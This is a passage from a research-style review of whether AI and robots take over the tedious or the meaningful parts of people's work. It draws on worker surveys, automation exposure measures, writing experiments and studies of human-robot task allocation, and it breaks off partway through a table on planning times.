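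Workers may also have different activities in mind when they rate the same task. One task in the study was to "prepare, draft, and review legal documents", and a lawyer might love drafting but hate reviewing. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl raise a similar possibility about occupations. Women who worked as machine operators, assemblers or inspectors found the work less meaningful than average, while men found it more meaningful. The men and women may have felt differently about the same work, or they may have been doing different jobs.

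Ratings can also change over time. If an AI takes over the sketching, the designer may come to value choosing among its sketches, or she may discover what drawing meant to her only after she has stopped. As AI improves, she may also see less need to be involved herself. Ghia and colleagues surveyed people only once and acknowledge that preferences may shift as AI develops. An employer relying on a single survey would have to decide how long the answers remain valid, and no study yet provides a basis for that decision.

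Other tasks matter because of what they do for the rest of the job. An hour of invoicing may be a rest between two hours of sketching. Resizing logos may bore a junior designer while teaching her how logos work. A dull weekly stocktake may be the only time two colleagues talk. In Bryce's analysis, people rated an activity about half a point more meaningful when they were interacting with others, a bigger difference than between work and leisure. A worker might give the stocktake a low score but miss the conversation if AI took over the task.

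A task can also seem pointless to the person doing it because the benefit goes to someone else. A nurse who records vital signs may never meet the doctor who relies on them. Ghia and colleagues note that tasks with high scores may serve compliance or accountability, and they recommend keeping those functions even if an AI performs them. In principle, an allocation rule can handle this by counting the worker's feelings separately from the value of the result. But the statement that nothing important would change mixes the two, because it is the worker's claim about consequences, and the worker may be wrong. If accountability requires a person who can answer for a decision, paperwork done by an AI may not provide it.

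### When the answers have consequences

The workers in these surveys had little reason to lie, because their answers didn't affect their jobs. They would have more reason if ratings decided who keeps which tasks. Suppose the studio subtracts meaning from cost, and the designer who values sketching at $6 an hour claims that it is worth $15. If she had answered honestly, she would have been left with the invoicing. Instead she sketches all day and gains $48 of meaning, while the studio loses $80 of invoices.

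Workers could also exaggerate how meaningful their tasks are to protect their jobs. A clerk who thinks half her work is pointless would be unwise to tell an employer who is looking for tasks to automate. A manager who wants to automate a popular task could lower its rating by combining it with tedious ones and asking workers to rate the bundle.

Giving each worker 100 points to divide among her tasks would stop her from claiming that everything is meaningful, but she would still have a reason to mislead. If a designer loves meeting clients and knows that her studio won't give those meetings to an AI, she can safely award them nothing and put all her points on tasks that are at risk. Her points would then show what she fears losing better than what she prefers. Asking her to give up pay to keep a task would make exaggeration costly, but her answer would also depend on how much pay she could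 afford to lose.

Averaging over many workers makes it harder for one person to manipulate the result. If four people rate a task, one of them can move the average by a point by answering 5 instead of 1. With 62 raters, the same lie moves it by only 0.06 points. But colleagues could still agree on their answers in advance, and the average wouldn't show that one designer values sketching at $6 an hour and another at $15.

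### Uses that the measures can support

The existing measures are good enough for auditing a workplace, where the aim is to find problems rather than to decide who does a particular task. Employers already use the Copenhagen questionnaire to assess psychological risks at work. *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III* tested it on a random sample of 2,847 employees in Sweden and another 1,818 at 51 workplaces. It found the questionnaire reliable enough for comparing workplaces. An employer introducing AI could survey staff before and after, much as Hackman and colleagues did with the bank clerks. Workers would have less reason to distort their answers if the survey were anonymous and only averages were reported.

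Scores for individual tasks could also help start a negotiation. If most of the people who process loan applications call the task pointless, their manager can ask whether the problem is the task, the software or the way she supervises it. Someone who relies on the paperwork can object before it disappears. The score may still be wrong, but people can correct it before anything changes.

To tax the automation of meaningful tasks, the government would also have to convert points on a scale into money, and none of these scales provides a way to do that. The scales may also measure the wrong thing, because the subsidy in Korinek and Juelfs's model depends partly on benefits that workers overlook. Asking workers how meaningful they find a task will not reveal those benefits.

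A legal threshold would not require a price, but it would make small errors matter. Suppose a law reserved a task for people if its average pointlessness score was below 2, and four workers rated a task whose true average was 2.5. If individual scores again varied by about one point, the task would be wrongly reserved for people about one time in six. A larger survey could reduce that risk, but workers and employers would know exactly which score they needed to reach.

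## Is AI taking the tedious tasks or the meaningful ones?

Task ratings can show patterns across thousands of tasks even when they are too imprecise to decide who should do a particular one. They suggest that workers would like AI to take the tasks they find pointless or repetitive, but that the tasks AI can do have little relation to the ones workers want it to take. The tasks AI could do may even be slightly more creative and enjoyable than the rest. Usage records show that people use AI for a lot of writing and analysis, but not whether they would rather have done that work themselves.

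### Which tasks could AI do?

The 202 workers who rated tasks for Ghia and colleagues' pointlessness scale also rated them on 28 other statements, such as whether a task needs new ideas, makes them happy or helps them build relationships. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work*, Ranjit and colleagues used all 33 statements to compare tasks with high and low AI exposure. Exposure is how far current or near-term AI could perform a task or greatly speed it up. The workers had rated only 171 tasks, so to get ratings for 10,131, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answer as a worker in each occupation might.

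To measure exposure, they used an index that links AI patents to tasks, and counted a task as exposed if it scored above the 75th percentile. They then limited the comparison to computer work, which left 3,179 exposed tasks and 2,349 less exposed ones, and ran this regression for each statement:

z(rating) = β₀ + β₁ × exposed + sector effect + occupation effect + error

Here z(rating) is how many standard deviations a task's rating is above or below the average. "Exposed" is 1 for exposed tasks and 0 for the others, so β₁ is the average gap between the two groups. The sector and occupation effects account for some whole occupations being more creative or enjoyable than others. Without them, a gap in creativity might only reflect art directors having more exposed tasks than bailiffs.

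Ranjit and colleagues found notable gaps on seven statements. They counted a gap as notable if it was at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale and statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Statement about the task | Gap in standard deviations (β₁) | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.23 | +0.29 (0.22 to 0.36) |
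| Makes the worker happy | +0.20 | +0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) |
| Gives freedom in how to do it | +0.19 | +0.11 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.10 | −0.11 (−0.17 to −0.04) |
| Helps build relationships | −0.13 | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.09) |
| Needs emotional awareness | −0.14 | −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.12) |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.18 | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.16) |

An art director's first page layout is one of the tasks exposed to AI that scored highest for both creativity and freedom, and the designer's sketches would probably be similar. Counselling students about personal problems is typical of the less exposed tasks.

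All seven gaps are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed task would score higher for creativity than a less exposed one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The workers also rated whether each task felt meaningful or worthwhile, which is the statement closest to meaningfulness itself. None of the seven gaps is for that statement or the five about pointlessness.

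Ranjit and colleagues argue that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment. Gaps this small are weak evidence that AI will take the best parts of people's work, but better evidence against the common expectation that AI will mainly take routine tasks and leave people the interesting ones.

The creativity gap is the largest in the table but the least secure. When the researchers used only the workers' own ratings of the 171 tasks, the other six gaps were in the same direction, but the creativity gap did not replicate. They suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. But the workers do these tasks for a living, and it is hard to see why GPT-4o's ratings would be more accurate. Alternatively, the 171 tasks may have varied too little in exposure to show the gap, because the researchers chose them partly for their high exposure.

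GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than the workers differed from one another. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not, and GPT-4o rated some kinds of work more positively than workers did. It could also underrate tasks that sound dull. On statements about human abilities such as empathy and judgment, it rated classifying and recording survey data 0.4 out of 4, while people rated it 3.2.

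Patents are an indirect guide to exposure too, since they show what inventors wanted to protect rather than what employers have bought. AI may also speed up an exposed task without taking it over, in which case the worker could keep the part she enjoys.

### Which tasks do workers want to hand over?

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The survey ran from January to May 2025, and the researchers call the resulting database WORKBank. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. They then rated tasks they knew from their own occupation by how much of each they would want an AI to do, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

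Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. When workers were favourable or neutral, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, given in 69% of responses. Repetitiveness was mentioned in 47% of these responses and stress in 26%. Strongly positive or negative average ratings were rarer, with 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less.

In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation." Another would never use AI to replace artists but might use it for project management.

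Across all 844 tasks, workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). The survey asked about enjoyment and job security just before automation, which may have strengthened both correlations. Even so, enjoyment explains only about 8% of the variation in how tasks rank by desire for automation, so workers would be willing to give up many tasks they like.

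Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how well AI could do each task. The correlation between these ratings and how much workers wanted each task automated was only 0.17. An employer who automated everything the experts thought AI could do would have taken away many tasks workers wanted to keep, along with those they were glad to lose.

This small positive correlation may be compatible with Ranjit and colleagues' finding that exposed tasks are slightly more enjoyable, since a busy worker may want to hand over a task she enjoys. The two teams also measured AI's abilities differently, one from patents and the other from expert opinion. Both relationships are very weak, which suggests that knowing what AI can do is little help in predicting how people feel about the work.

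Neither team measured comparative advantage, so even a task that AI does well may not be one it should take.

### The four zones

By combining workers' wishes with the experts' ratings, Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four zones:

| | AI can do the task | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want AI to do it** | Green Light | R&D Opportunity |
| **Workers don't want AI to do it** | Red Light | Low Priority |

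If the designer is typical of her sector, her sketches would fall in the Red Light zone and her invoices probably in the Green Light zone.

The researchers then used a language model to match tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies. They described a mismatch because 41.0% of the matches were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers have little desire for automation. But workers' average desire was 3 or lower for 53.9% of all tasks. If the zones use the same cut-off, start-ups chose unwanted tasks somewhat less often than if they had picked at random. The number of start-ups per task also did not differ significantly between zones. The start-ups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes, rather than targeting the tasks workers most wanted to keep.

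The experts' ratings describe AI in early 2025 and are now out of date. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tests based on work that people in the WORKBank survey wanted to hand over. Reporters, for example, were especially keen to give away checking facts against several sources. On the harder half of the tests, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 21.9%. A year later, the best score was 45.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7. The grading is strict, because a system gets credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step is right. Opus 4.7 did best on tasks from the arts, with 64.2%, but the tests cover only work that people in those occupations were willing to give up.

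As AI improves, tasks move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. A task that workers don't want automated is Low Priority while AI can't do it, but becomes a Red Light task once AI can. If AI could eventually do every task on the list, each one would be in either the Green Light or Red Light zone, depending only on whether workers want it automated.

### How involved do workers want to be?

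Workers may want help with a task without wanting to give it up. To capture this, Shao and colleagues created the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the AI does the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
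- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. The project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, lists a difference of two levels for 16.4% of tasks.

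Shao and colleagues interpret the higher levels as a desire for more agency. But the survey asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, so some workers may have had less faith in AI than the experts did. The reason matters because better AI would lead workers who doubt it to hand over more of the work, but not workers who stay involved because they like it.

### What do people use AI for?

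In its June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Of work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% a draft email and 6% a summary or analysis. The data can't show whether a draft email was a chore or a delicate letter that someone would have liked to write themselves.

Creative writing was mostly personal, with only 13% done for work, while marketing content and blog posts were about 80% work-related. Much of the creative writing done outside work was fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. People presumably write these for pleasure, so using AI for a creative task doesn't always mean they want to get rid of it.

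How much people hand over also depends on the tool. In half of the chat conversations that produced a blog post or article, the user and Claude went back and forth at least 13 times. In Claude Code, which can work on its own for longer, the typical session that produced one had a single human instruction, so the user had little chance to shape the piece.

The range of uses is growing. By February 2026 the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude's website and apps, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people were also collaborating with Claude slightly more often, instead of handing over whole tasks. In its January report, Anthropic took into account how often Claude succeeds and found that Claude could do much of the work of both data entry clerks, whose job is largely routine, and database architects, whose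 job involves a good deal of design.

People's use of AI may not reflect what workers want. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of those occupations may employ few people, however, which would make the mismatch less striking.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. Instead, they turned to monitoring the agents and building tools to keep track of them, which the researchers call "meta-work". Few companies use AI this heavily, but this example shows that handing over tedious tasks need not leave people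 with only the meaningful ones, because AI can also create new tasks that nobody rated in 2025.

Other employers are changing whole roles too. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies, all Claude customers, described few layoffs but less hiring. They said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

### What do people want to keep?

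A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026), used almost the same question as WORKBank. It asked 289 American adults about 45 activities at work and at home between April and July 2026. On a scale from 0 (AI should do none of it) to 4 (AI should do all of it), workplace tasks averaged 1.96 and creative work 1.93, both close to "a moderate amount". People were more willing to hand over travel planning (2.40) and less willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51).

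People who worried that AI would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation, but the effect was small. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered the desired level of automation by about 0.3 points. One extra point of trust in the AI, also on a five-point scale, raised it by 0.47. The wider public may be more reluctant to automate, since everyone in the survey had used AI before and most viewed it positively. Respondents were also not necessarily rating tasks from their own jobs.

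The WORKBank interviews also suggest that reliability worries people more than loss of meaning. About 28% of workers expressed fears or negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI. Of these, 45% doubted that it would work well, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% (less than 5% of everyone interviewed) were concerned about its lack of human qualities, including the loss of a "human touch" or creative control. But people who don't yet trust AI may not have thought much about what they would miss if it worked.

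For its June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, nearly a third of them in computing and mathematical jobs. Over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, to have careers that still mattered, or to see new kinds of jobs appear. Just over half hoped AI would take over tedious work. The people who delegated the most to AI were also the most optimistic about how it would affect the meaning of their work over the next year, but this may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more.

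Respondents most often said that AI would never be able to do work that needs judgment and an understanding of the situation. Many, especially those with at least 15 years' experience, also named building trust and managing people. This fits Ranjit and colleagues' finding that AI exposure is lower for tasks involving relationships. Some of those tasks may be among the more meaningful ones, since Bryce found that people rated activities as more meaningful when interacting with others. But a manager who thinks AI will never be able to handle a difficult conversation with an employee may still wish it could.

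Some artists wanted help with their workflow but not their content, a distinction that task ratings can easily obscure. An art director preparing a layout decides what the page should look like and then adjusts the spacing until everything fits. The occupational database behind these surveys counts both as one task, so a high exposure score doesn't show which part AI would take.

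## What happens to workers' sense of meaning when machines take over tasks?

Exposure scores measure which tasks AI could do, but not how people feel about their work after a machine takes over some of it. The longest record comes from factories, where industrial robots were welding, packing and painting well before chatbots could write a report. Robots and chatbots take over different kinds of work, but both change the mix of tasks for people who keep their jobs.

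### Robots in European industry

In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined counts of industrial robots with surveys of workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries. The robot data start in 2005, and the surveys sampled different workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021. They turned workers' answers about whether their work was useful and fulfilling into an index with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and built similar indices for autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory.

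Simply comparing industries that added many robots with industries that added few could be misleading. If Spanish food companies buy robots because they are losing customers, their workers may find the job less meaningful because the business is in trouble, not because of the robots. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many robots an industry buys but should not affect its workers' feelings in any other way. They used robot adoption in the same industry in the other countries to predict how many robots Spanish food companies would have added, and then tested whether work was less meaningful where the prediction was higher.

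Trouble limited to Spanish food companies can't change the prediction, which is based on the rest of Europe. But a shock to food companies everywhere could still distort the result. Workers' choices could also distort it if people who care a lot about meaning avoid industries with many robots.

Doubling robotisation lowered meaningfulness by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. Competence and relatedness fell by 0.6% and 0.3%, but those results were less reliable. The 0.9% drop in meaningfulness is about 0.45 points on the index, or less than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

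Larger increases in robots would do more harm, though probably less than the researchers calculated. In 2020 the food industry had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and the car industry had 629. The researchers estimated that raising the food industry to the car industry's level, a 750% increase, would lower meaningfulness by 6.8%, which is about 7.5 times the 0.9% loss from a doubling. However, their model measures robots on a nearly logarithmic scale, so each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, which puts the loss below 3%, or a little over 0.1 standard deviations. The purpose workshop at the consumer goods multinational raised meaning by a similar amount.

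Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. People who worked with computers lost none, perhaps because they controlled the machines. But the loss of meaningfulness was much the same whatever people's tasks, education, age or gender. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev suggest that people may find meaning in the goals their tasks serve rather than in the tasks themselves. If so, letting workers keep their favourite tasks would protect less meaning than the allocation rules imply. However, the researchers knew only which industry people worked in, not whether they had ever worked with a robot, so they could easily have missed differences between tasks.

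Robots seemed to increase autonomy only in the 2021 survey, possibly because workers had adapted by then. But that survey took place by phone during the pandemic, and graduates made up 54% of its sample, compared with about 30% in the earlier rounds.

Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023), in *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, used a similar method to find out how the tasks had changed. They considered whether robots could do all of the routine work, which would give people more time to solve problems and talk to customers, or only part of it, which would leave people with whatever the machines couldn't manage. In car factories, for example, robots fit windscreens but technicians still replace the broken ones, so someone who used to do both now has less variety.

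The results matched the second possibility. Robots made work less physically demanding, and workers presumably didn't miss the heavy lifting. But their jobs also became more routine on average, with less mental challenge and less human contact. An employer who automated only the tasks that people were glad to lose could therefore still make their jobs less meaningful.

A single machine can also affect colleagues so differently that an average across the workplace might show no change. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev describe a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists had more time to advise patients and found their work more interesting. Their assistants, who used to know where every medicine belonged, now just loaded packets into the robot, which put them in the right place. The technicians gained status because the robot often got stuck and only they were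 allowed to fix it.

Other research on robots has had mixed results. In Norway, robots made workers more afraid of being replaced, which lowered their job satisfaction. In Germany, one team found no effect on job satisfaction. In the United States, robots reduced workplace injuries, but mental health got worse.

### Copying from AI or working with it

Experiments on generative AI assign the tool at random, so the results don't depend on who chooses to use it. Their main weakness is that the tasks are brief and rarely matter to the people doing them.

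Tkacik (2026), in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, describes an experiment by Yidan Yin of Penn State and three researchers at the University of Southern California. They gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management two writing tasks similar to their everyday work. For the first task, one group wrote unaided, another used AI to develop their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answers. Everyone did the second task unaided.

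After the first task, people who copied from AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote unaided. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. People who collaborated with AI scored about the same as those who wrote unaided. The two AI groups did the same kind of task, so the difference between them came from how they used AI.

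Copying also increased people's enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. An employer who tests an AI tool by asking staff only whether they like it could therefore miss the loss of meaning.

*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 people, found that using AI reduced their sense of meaning and ownership, though the effect was weaker among those with high job satisfaction.

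Some experiments ask people to imagine the work instead of doing it. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) summarises three by Zhang and Amos, who compared ordinary creative work with writing prompts for an AI and with correcting its output. Participants thought both ways of using AI would be less meaningful than working without it, largely because they would have less autonomy and fewer chances to use their skills. They may have been poor at predicting how they would feel, however, since Yin's team found no such loss among people who actually collaborated with AI.

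People can work with AI without sharing every step. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story on each of two days. The students wrote the first story alone and the second with an early version of ChatGPT, under one of three randomly assigned arrangements.

| Arrangement | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
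|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI; student approves or rejects | AI; student approves or rejects |
| Human Creativity | Student | AI; student approves or rejects |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

On the second day, students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups. They also expressed less pride in their stories, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". Their average rating for the flexibility of the process fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, while the other groups' ratings had no comparable fall. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences between the groups' changes in satisfaction and flexibility were small enough to be due to chance.

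Students who planned their own stories and left the drafting to AI were not significantly less proud of them than students who collaborated with AI throughout. Planning usually takes a fairly small part of the time needed to write a story, so AI could do most of the work without a clear loss of satisfaction. Hosanagar and Ahn conclude that real creative control may matter more than whether writers have it only at the start or throughout.

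Leaving everything to the AI had no obvious advantage in return. The three groups took about the same total time. The quality of the approve-only group's stories fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to the Copilot group's. Students who had written the best stories unaided also did worse when they could only approve than when they could plan.

Today's AI systems write much better than the one the students used, so approving the AI's work might now save time and produce a good story. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the quality and speed results to change as AI improves, but think the differences in satisfaction will last longer because people want control over creative work. If they are right, employers will have more to gain from leaving people out, even though workers will lose as much satisfaction as before.

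### Going back to unaided work

Using AI for one task can affect how people feel about tasks they still do themselves. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues with 3,500 participants. The tasks included drafting an email, writing a Facebook post and reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both unaided. Those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (the desire to do something for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom.

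If a designer finds invoicing more boring because AI now does her sketches, a studio that considers only the loss of sketching will underestimate what she loses.

In Yin's experiment, people who had copied from AI still felt less confident and found less meaning in the work after doing the second task unaided. They were also 21% less satisfied with what they had produced than people who had written unaided both times. The drop in satisfaction was smaller for people who had collaborated with AI.

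Wu and colleagues think AI makes people feel disconnected from their work because they are not fully in charge of the result. Another possible explanation is contrast, where writing an email yourself feels slow after you have watched an AI do it in seconds. If people feel disconnected, employers should be able to help by giving them more control over the AI, but if the problem is contrast, any tool that saves a lot of effort could make unaided work feel worse. Wu and colleagues recommend alternating between assisted and unaided tasks, which could be risky if contrast is to blame, because people would repeatedly switch back to unaided work.

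None of this shows how long the effects last. Yin warns that passive use will leave employees feeling alienated in the long term, but her experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes. The benefits of AI can be temporary. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang describe an experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Using ChatGPT increased their job satisfaction, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later.

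### When only the label changes

AI might make work feel less meaningful even when a person's task stays the same. To test this, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told half the participants that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI software had. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task before and after judging the slogans, and could then suggest a slogan of their own.

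The AI label lowered the meaningfulness of the task by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers measured the change. The effect was statistically significant only when they combined the samples from both countries. The effect on effort was clearer. About a quarter of participants suggested a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. Nearly all the reduction came from the Dutch participants, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

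In Gans's model, a machine can cause this kind of loss of meaning without replacing anyone. The experiment suggests the loss is small, at least for a task that takes a few minutes and that nobody depends on for a living. A designer who has spent years learning to draw might react more strongly to the same news about her own work.

People don't always put in less effort after seeing AI's work. In another experiment that Nikolova, Milanova and Wang discuss, Abel and Johnson let people read the end of a short story in return for copying out text. Participants who believed ChatGPT had written the story copied about 19% more words than those who believed a person had. But only people who wanted to read on did the copying, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

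### Evidence from people's jobs

Surveys of workers cover real jobs and longer periods, and most find weaker effects than the experiments. Giuntella and colleagues found that German workers in occupations exposed to AI were generally no more or less satisfied with their jobs or lives than others, and may have been more satisfied with their health. Those who worked directly with AI had slightly lower well-being. Bryson and colleagues found that workers in Finland who used AI more intensively were slightly more engaged in their work, but no more or less satisfied with their jobs.

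*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* analyzes data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. Employees more exposed to AI at work reported slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction. However, the measure of exposure included software that assigns work and tracks employees, so some people may have scored high without AI taking over any of their tasks.

The weak survey results don't necessarily contradict the experiments. According to figures that Nikolova, Milanova and Wang cite, people used generative AI for only 5.2% of working hours in the United States in early 2026, and for 1.5% to 2.8% in the European countries surveyed. Suppose an American worker copied from AI during all those hours and found them 10% less meaningful, as in Yin's experiment. If the rest of her work felt as meaningful as before, her average would fall by only about 0.5%, which few surveys could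 detect. The effect would grow as she used AI for more of her work. Opposite effects can also offset each other in an average, as they would have at the hospital pharmacy.

Surveying the same people twice makes it easier to tell what came first. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, did this with 313 employees and used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts people's later answers from their earlier ones. For motivation, a simple version of the model would be:

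later motivation = a + b × earlier motivation + c × earlier AI use + d × earlier burnout + error

If c is negative, people who reported more AI use in the first survey had lower motivation in the second than people who started out equally motivated and equally burned out but used AI less. Wang and Li found this pattern for intrinsic motivation, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect unmotivated people turning to AI. They also found that AI use predicted more burnout. But a heavy workload could both lead people to use AI and wear them out, and we can't rule that out unless the model includes workload.

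Another study, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026, surveyed the same technology employees twice. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), employees who saw a greater risk of AI replacing them were more likely to burn out, because they worked compulsively to defend their position. The effect was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful. The study measured fear of replacement rather than the loss of any task, so an employer's promise to let people keep their favourite tasks might reduce the harm only if they believed it.

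Fear of job loss doesn't seem to explain the results for robots. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev found that people who expected to lose their jobs considered their work less meaningful, but robots did not increase that difference.

A widely discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that AI made scientists less satisfied with their jobs, but MIT has disowned it, so it cannot count as evidence.

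### Dividing a task instead of assigning it

In both Yin's experiment and the story-writing experiment, people who did the same task felt differently about it depending on how they used AI. Neither experiment compared different kinds of task, so the results can't show whether the way people use AI matters more than which task it takes over. But they suggest that a studio has options besides giving all the sketching to either the designer or the AI.

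The designer with an m of $15 gained $120 of meaning by sketching all day, while the studio lost $80 of invoices. Suppose she spends a quarter of each hour working out an idea and the rest drawing it. If she works out the ideas for the same eight sketches and the AI draws them, she needs only two hours and can spend the other six on invoices.

The AI then spends its two hours drawing all 20 sketches, and the designer completes 12 invoices. That is four fewer than under the lowest-cost division, which costs $40, compared with $80 when she draws the sketches herself. Sharing the sketches is better than letting her draw them if she keeps more than $80 of the $120 of meaning. The results for students who planned their stories and left the drafting to AI suggest that she might, but she would probably keep much less if she only approved the AI's ideas.

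Using AI could still cancel out the benefit by making unaided work feel worse. If it made each of the designer's six hours of invoicing feel about $7 worse, sharing the work would be no better than sketching all day, even if she kept all $120.

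## What happens when workers choose which tasks the machine does?

In the experiments on writing with AI, researchers decided how much of the work each person would leave to the software. An employer could instead let workers decide, and would have less need to measure how meaningful each task is, because the workers already know. Engineers have debated how to divide tasks between people and machines since the 1950s. Several experiments with assembly robots now show what happens when workers choose, though only some of the experiments measured the effect on output.

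### From Fitts's list to leftover tasks

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better, as part of a report on air traffic control. According to *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues, 2023), people's strengths on the list included noticing faint sights and sounds, reasoning inductively, improvising and exercising judgment. Machines were listed as better at routine work, deduction and doing several things at once.

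Dividing work by Fitts's list means assigning each task to the person or machine that does it better, which is a test of absolute rather than comparative advantage. In the studio, the AI would get both the sketches and the invoices, and the designer would have nothing to do.

Critics argue that this approach leads to "leftover" allocation, where engineers automate everything they can and people do whatever remains. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the remainder can make a bad job. The operator keeps the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine. Watching is dull when almost nothing happens, and even motivated people can't concentrate on it for more than about half an hour. When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over at the most difficult moment, using skills that have faded from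 lack of practice.

Later methods give more weight to the work left for people. Some scheduling programs factor in physical strain as well as speed, and work psychologists recommend giving people varied tasks and letting them plan the work they carry out. *Teaming with robots* offers guidelines for both works councils and workplace designers.

*Adaptive Task Sharing between Humans and Collaborative Robots in a Manufacturing Environment* (Schmidbauer and Schlund, 2022) describes a method that leaves much of the decision to the worker. Engineers first list the tasks and check whether a robot arm can reach, lift and grip the parts safely. They permanently assign the worker only the tasks the robot can't do, and the robot only the tasks that would strain the worker's body. Before each run, the worker divides the remaining tasks on a screen by dragging each one to her own row or the robot's. The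 software reminds her to consider whether the split gives her enough variety, but doesn't recommend a split.

This flexibility costs money before anyone chooses a task. If either party might drive the screws, the workstation needs both a hand screwdriver and a screwdriving attachment for the robot. Safety rules are written for workplaces that stay the same, so each possible split should have its own risk assessment. One product the researchers studied had 13 shareable tasks, so it had 2¹³, or 8,192, possible splits. But a factory may want the flexibility for other reasons. Schmidbauer (2022), in *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots*, found that the most economical split depends on how many units the factory is making.

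### Do people prefer control or efficiency?

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) expected people to like having some control over who did what, but to dislike having to plan everything. They recruited 24 people around a university campus to fetch and build eight Lego kits. Each participant worked with a robot that could only fetch and a human assistant who could do both. Every participant tried three ways of assigning the tasks, and the order in which they tried them varied. The robot always decided the sequence of the tasks.

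| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
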